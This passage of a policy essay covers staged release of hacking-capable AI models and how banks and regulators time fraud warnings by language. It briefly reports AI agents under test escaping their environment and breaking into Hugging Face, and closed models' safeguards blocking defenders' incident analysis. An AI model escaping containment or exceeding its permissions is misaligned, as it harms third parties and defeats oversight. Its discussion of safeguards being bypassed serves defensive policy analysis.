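Z.ai used staged access too, but for days instead of months. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. The company therefore planned its two-week hold for testing by security partners, an arrangement that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as tiered access. It published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. (Another report gives 28 August.)

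A hold of 11 days is enough for partners to measure how dangerous a model is, and perhaps to fix a few urgent flaws. An organisation that needs 90 days would be 79 days short (11 − 0 − 90 = −79). The hold could also have given Z.ai time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues easily bypassed them after the release. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, and have set no date for ending this requirement.

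Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by filtering cyberattack material out of its training data. The company says this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026). The previous model scored 33 per cent.

The effect looks small when measured in time. Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 2.96 logits, and the filtering removed 0.80 of that, or 27 per cent. If hacking ability grew steadily over the roughly three months between the two models, Moonshot delayed it by three or four weeks. Filtering has an advantage over refusals, because training the model to stop refusing doesn't restore the missing knowledge. But anyone with the weights can train the model further on cyberattack material, and nobody seems to have published how much that would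 cost for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The filtering presumably also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks.

### The dispute over access

The case for restricting Mythos Preview was that the software industry needed time to prepare. Simon Willison, an independent software developer with no part in the project, accepted that argument on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Mozilla's experience in April is the best evidence that he was right. The 10,000 flaws are weaker evidence, since finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed.

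European critics mostly objected to who had made the choice and who had been left out. Claudia Plattner, head of the BSI, thought that whether such tools would ever be openly sold would affect national and European security and sovereignty. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin nonprofit KIRA, said that Europe had no plan for securing access. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, were troubled that a private company was deciding who got access.

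Giving the decision to a government doesn't guarantee a fairer result. The June directive shut out defenders in allied countries and, for a while, most Americans too. Some American defenders had already lost access for political reasons. Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic* argues that relying on OpenAI alone was a poor strategy for a country that needed every leading tool as soon as it became available.

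How much an excluded country loses depends on the software. A Hungarian who uses Firefox benefited from Mozilla's early access as soon as the updates arrived, just as an American did. But no Glasswing partner is likely to have examined Hungary's tax system or a local bank's own app. Access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may have helped a little, though it can't check every member state's software. By the strictest measure, direct access came too late for these local systems, because most organisations couldn't apply for a Mythos model until 42 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

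Developers can also give defenders a model's findings without direct access to the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes, and that security companies would build it into their products. This reaches organisations that would never pass a background check for direct access, but they still depend on Anthropic and on the US government's view of who may be a customer.

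Defenders can avoid that dependence by running open models on their own computers. AISI points out that no provider can change or withdraw these models afterwards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, relied on one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used the open-weight GLM-5.2, which also kept passwords and attacker data inside the company, according to the incident report that the Hacker News commenter foo12bar quotes.

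Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The July incident partly supports Delangue, because it shows that an open model can help during an attack. But GLM-5.2 was then well behind the best closed models at hacking, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the most dangerous models. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers the kind of analysis that its safeguards might otherwise block, but it is too slow for a company that applies in the middle of an attack, and by default it requires users to let Anthropic keep their data. A bank that wants both Defense Access and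 a backup should get approved in advance and keep a capable open model installed.

### Choosing an order

Anthropic estimated that, for most partners in the second group, a major attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people. Hungary's population is less than a tenth of that, so a system serving only Hungary could not meet a 100-million-person threshold. The number of people affected also doesn't measure how much difference early access would make.

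With a release lag of 140 days, an organisation that gets access on day 56 has 84 days before the open model arrives. If it can finish in 84 days, admitting it at launch would save no exposure. If it needs 100 days, admission at launch saves 16 days, and if it needs 140 or more, it saves the full 56. The time to fix has to include the customers' time, because a router is still vulnerable until its owner installs the update. In this invented example, a developer has to decide whom to admit first:

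| Organisation | Days to fix, including customers | People affected | Days of exposure saved | Saving in million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | 40 | 200 million | 0 | 0 |
| Router maker | 150 | 20 million | 56 | 1,120 |
| Hungarian payment network | 200 | 9.5 million | 56 | 532 |
| Regional power company | 100 | 5 million | 16 | 80 |

The browser maker could wait for the second round without harm, even though ranking by number of people served would put it first. The payment network comes second despite its size. The order could change if the open model arrived much sooner, or if hostile governments already had a similar model, because the browser's users would then need the fixes at once. A developer who isn't sure how long the open model will take to arrive should repeat the calculation with several values.

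When an ability is dangerous mainly in one language, defenders who serve speakers of that language should get access first. Suppose again that the release lag for cloned Hungarian voices is 18 months, and that the developer lets the bank in Budapest test the closed program after two months. If the bank needs nine months to train its staff and change how it checks payments, it has 18 − 2 − 9 = 7 months to spare, or fewer if criminals find a way to use the closed program. The Budapest bank should get access before a large American bank, even one that asked first and has far more customers, because few of those customers would answer a call in Hungarian.

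## Timing warnings for each language and region

The bank in Budapest can train its staff and tighten its payment checks in private, but its customers will get the calls from cloned voices. If the bank warns them too late, the first victims will have heard nothing, but many customers will forget a warning that comes years before the calls begin.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have a rule for such decisions, the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Applied to crime, the rule is to warn when

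chance of arrival before the next review > cost of the warning / loss it would prevent.

Suppose a warning costs the bank 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20. The bank should then warn when the chance of arrival is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. At the hazard of 0.08 a month estimated from the invented table of eight markets, the chance of arrival within a month is 7.7 per cent, so a bank that reviews its forecast every month should warn now.

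Two organisations can rightly respond differently to the same forecast. In an example from *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the chance of rain is 10 per cent, and only people whose precautions cost less than a tenth of their possible loss should take them. By this rule, a smaller bank that would pay 2 units to prevent a loss of 20 should wait at a forecast of 10 per cent, because its cost is exactly a tenth of its loss.

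The loss in the rule is only the loss that the warning prevents. If the calls would cost customers 100 units, a warning that stops 20 per cent of the losses prevents 20 units. A warning that stops only 2 per cent prevents 2 units, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent.

False alarms can cost more than the postage, because customers who hear a warning that comes to nothing may ignore the next one. If C is the cost of the warning, L the loss it would prevent and R the extra cost of a false alarm, the threshold becomes

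(C + R) / (L + R).

With R at 5, the chance needed to justify a warning is 6/25, or 24 per cent, so a 7.7 per cent chance is no longer enough. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) reaches a similar result for a weather service that can warn early or at the standard time. When retracting an early warning counted as 15 times worse than not giving one, forecasters needed more confidence to warn early than to warn at the standard time.

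A bank risks raising a false alarm when it warns customers that a particular scam is about to arrive. Advice to hang up and ring the bank back doesn't carry that risk, so the bank can give it today.

### Audiences and triggers

Preparation time moves the decision earlier. If the bank needs nine months to change its payment checks and puts off starting by a month, the new checks will be ready in ten months. The delay does harm if criminals have arrived by then, so the bank should look at the chance of arrival within ten months. Suppose the hazard is only 0.01 a month. The chance of arrival within one month is 1 per cent, so a text message to customers can wait. Within ten months it is 9.5 per cent, so the nine-month project should start now. (For the project, the cost is that of starting a month sooner, and the loss is what the extra month of protection would prevent. The example keeps their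 ratio at 5 per cent.)

A trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that raises the hazard enough to change the decision. The bank might use these, with invented preparation times:

| Audience | Time to prepare | Threshold | Monthly hazard at which to start | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and phone companies | 9 months | 5% | 0.005 | open-weight voice software passes the Hungarian listening test |
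| Police and computer emergency teams | 3 months | 5% | 0.013 | a seller adds Hungarian voices or templates for Hungarian banks |
| The public | a few days | 24% | 0.27 | first confirmed theft in a country that usually comes before Hungary |

At a hazard of 0.08, banks and police should already be preparing, but it is too early to tell customers to expect cloned voices. Regulators can brief the industry separately from the public. Japan's Financial Services Agency (金融庁) had met with financial firms about AI threats by May 2026, according to its magazine *アクセスFSA* (2026).

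The bank should check each trigger against past cases. If ten earlier tools reached Slovakia and three of them reached Hungary within the following month, a new tool that appears in Slovakia has about a 30 per cent chance of reaching Hungary within a month, which is high enough for a public warning. If only one did, the bank should warn only its fraud team. Ten tools are a small sample, so the bank should revise the figure as more arrive.

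The bank also has to hear about the Slovak case quickly. INTERPOL can send police forces a "purple notice" describing a criminal method, but the bank may have to wait for police in its own country to pass it on. A direct agreement with a few Slovak banks would probably be faster.

*'Simply being aware is no longer sufficient protection'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than half of British scam victims paid within 30 minutes of contact. A public warning therefore has to reach customers before the scammer calls, or interrupt the call.

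### Trials of warnings

Mass messages have a poor record. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord told customers over 40 to hang up on anyone who asked for personal information by phone. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, compared 247 fraud victims from the six months on either side of the message with 1,200 other customers. They found no significant effect, although 149 of the frauds took place by phone. A study with so few victims could have missed a modest benefit, and some customers may never have read the message. One of the bank's fraud experts also thought it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

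Warnings worked better when a person delivered them or when something made people pay attention. Jensen and colleagues review three trials of such warnings. In 2003, volunteers phoned people whose names were on fraudsters' call lists, and those who heard a warning were less likely to accept a fake sales pitch within the next five days. A 2014 trial with 895 past victims found that a warning helped even when it described a different fraud from the one they then faced. A warning about the same fraud led to more outright refusals, but its effect faded between two and four weeks. In a 2022 trial, a short video or text about investment fraud still had an effect after six months if people got a reminder at three months. The bank should therefore warn people close to the expected arrival and repeat the warning within three months.

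Warnings also help when shown at the moment of danger. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), labels on suspicious emails cut clicks on simulated phishing from 3,964 to 1,427, and longer labels cut them to 1,289. But the labels depend on a filter to detect suspicious emails, and filters can be much less accurate in languages such as Bangla.

Phone calls are harder to interrupt. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) found that blind and sighted people heeded spoken warnings, but it used only English and American scams and tested only the first step, in which a recording asks the listener to press one. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) took people through a whole voice-phishing script, and a single warning did not significantly raise their suspicion. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

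Tips for spotting scams can make people more suspicious of genuine messages too. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, showed 1,000 Kenyans 12 messages, some genuine and some fraudulent. Halfway through, half of the participants received common tips, such as looking for grammar mistakes. Those who received the tips then caught more scams but also rejected more genuine messages, so overall they were no better at telling the two apart, though they were more confident. Only people with more education or more experience of digital finance improved.

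A programme in Uganda has people practise responding to scams instead of giving them tips. GASA's *Uganda IVR Fraud Policy Brief* describes a free phone story about a couple with a small business. Listeners decide under time pressure how the couple should respond to a scammer, then hear what happens. The story teaches them to stop, check through a trusted channel and then act, whatever the scam. Innovations for Poverty Action's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud* reports pilot results indicating that such lessons can reduce victimisation at almost no cost per extra user. The organisation helped to run the programme, so an outside trial would be stronger evidence.

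AI shopping agents may be easier to warn than people. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a one-sentence reminder that some websites are scams raised agents' detection of fraudulent sites by 25 percentage points and lowered their task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. That drop is small compared with the overcaution in Kenya, though agents and people faced different tests.

### Japan's alerts on hijacked brokerage accounts

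In March 2025 Japanese investors began to tell reporters and social media that someone had sold their shares and bought unfamiliar ones, according to *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected*. Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) updated its public alert on 18 April, when 12 brokers had reported fraudulent trades (The Record's *Japan warns of hundreds of millions of dollars in unauthorized trades* calls the alert "urgent"). These are the FSA's monthly figures, with later revisions from 日本時事新聞's *証券口座の不正取引、10月は139件 前月の3件から急増、売却額は約48億円* (2026):

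| Month | Unauthorised trades | Events |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 34 | |
| March 2025 | 935 | victims' stories appear |
| April 2025 | 3,033 | the FSA updates its alert |
| May 2025 | 2,440 | |
| September 2025 | 195 | |
| October 2025 | 375 | the FSA tightens its rules on logins |
| June 2026 | 104 | deadline for the new logins |
| July 2026 | 5 | |
| September 2026 | 3 | |
| October 2026 | 139 | |

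The official figures available at the time were lower than the later ones. That spring, Infosecurity Magazine's *Japanese Account Hijackers Make $2bn+ of Illegal Trades* gave the official count of break-ins as 65 in January, 43 in February and 1,420 in March. The FSA later put the counts at 144, 97 and 2,321. A trigger set at 100 break-ins a month would have fired for January on the later figures but not on the early ones.

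Fraudulent trades fell by a fifth in May, but the alert may not have caused the drop. *Japan’s Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May* (Kirui, 2025) reports that the number of affected brokers rose from 10 to 16, and that the regulator said attackers were moving to smaller firms that might have weaker security. Brokers were also starting to require a second login step, such as a one-time code. Such codes don't stop real-time phishing, and the security company Trend Micro argued in June 2025 that the extra step hadn't reduced the hijackings.

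The steepest proportional fall came after brokers changed their systems. In July 2025 the FSA asked them to make phishing-resistant logins mandatory by the end of June 2026. One such login is a passkey, a digital key on the customer's device that doesn't work on a fake site. In November 2025 the FSA asked brokers to move faster because cases were rising again. Trades then fell from 104 in June 2026 to 5 in July. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the new logins helped. The FSA has not explained the rebound in October.

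Brokers had nearly a year to make this change, so a warning that waits for the first Japanese victims would come far too late. Trend Micro notes that similar attacks had already appeared in the West and elsewhere in Asia, including Taiwan and South Korea. Those cases could have been the trigger for brokers to act. Before relying on such a trigger, a regulator should count the foreign attacks that never reached Japan.

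Alerts about bank fraud had no visible effect either. Japanese authorities warned the public in April and August 2023, but losses kept growing and reached a record ¥8.01 billion by the end of November, according to a joint notice from the police and the FSA. Losses might have grown faster without the alerts, but there is no comparison group to test this. China Daily's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026) reports that companies' losses more than quadrupled in 2025 to about ¥4.7 billion. Banks should therefore also write to the accounts departments of their business customers.

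### Switching languages on a suspicious call

South Africans often mix languages in one conversation, and Anna Collard of KnowBe4 suggests using this to test callers. When a caller claims to be from a bank, the customer can switch to their home language mid-sentence. Gibson says a synthetic voice or an overseas worker with a script will stall, start repeating things or push the conversation back to English. A parent who gets a call in their child's voice can ask, in the family's language, about something only the two of them know.

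The test fails against scam centres that employ local speakers, as Collard acknowledges. It can also wrongly flag a genuine bank employee who doesn't speak Tshivenda. Suppose that half of 100 calls claiming to come from a bank are scams, and that 20 of the 50 scammers and 25 of the 50 real employees speak the customer's language. Of the 45 callers who pass, 20 are scammers, so passing the test lowers the chance of a scam only from 50 to 44 per cent. The customer may still feel much safer, just as the Kenyan tips raised confidence without improving judgement.

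No published trial seems to have tested the advice. Until one does, South Africans should hang up on a caller who fails the language test, but they should not trust a caller just for passing it. Ringing back on the number printed on the card works whatever language the caller speaks. Asking about a shared memory will also stay useful for longer than the language test, because the caller has to know a secret as well as speak fluently. Banks that recommend the language test should run a listening panel in isiZulu and withdraw the advice once synthetic voices start to pass.

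### How warnings go wrong

A warning issued only in English can miss the people who are losing the protection their language gave them. If scammers begin using cloned voices in isiZulu, older people who read little English will need to hear about it in isiZulu, perhaps by phone or radio. Translating and recording the warning takes time, so banks should prepare it before the trigger for issuing it is met.

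A warning can also show criminals how to commit the crime if it reveals which of the bank's checks a cloned voice got past. Customers don't need those details to know what to do. The bank can instead give them to police and other banks under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use to limit how widely information may be shared.

Criminals imitate warnings too. In November 2026 the Council of Anti-Phishing Japan published examples of emails impersonating brokers, including notices that passkeys were now mandatory and a warning about scam emails. FORSMILE, a Japanese technology blog, points out that some brokers really were making passkeys mandatory, so customers couldn't judge an email by its subject line. It advises them to use the broker's app or their own bookmark. The bank in Budapest should put its warnings in its app and leave out links, since Kubilay and colleagues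 found signs that people mistake genuine messages with scam-like features for scams.

Advice goes out of date when criminals adapt, as has happened with the tip to look for bad grammar. Even advice to use passkeys needs a caveat. In October 2026 the broker ＳＭＢＣ日興証券's *パスキー等を保存している「Apple Account」や「Google アカウント」の乗っ取り被害にご注意ください* (2026) warned that someone who hijacks a customer's Apple or Google account may be able to use the passkeys stored there.

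The advice in the FSA's notice of 6 November 2026 should stay useful for longer, because none of it requires customers to notice bad Japanese. After a series of data leaks, the FSA told bank customers to expect more convincing fake emails. It asked them not to click links casually or reuse passwords, and to use phishing-resistant logins and report unfamiliar transactions to their bank.
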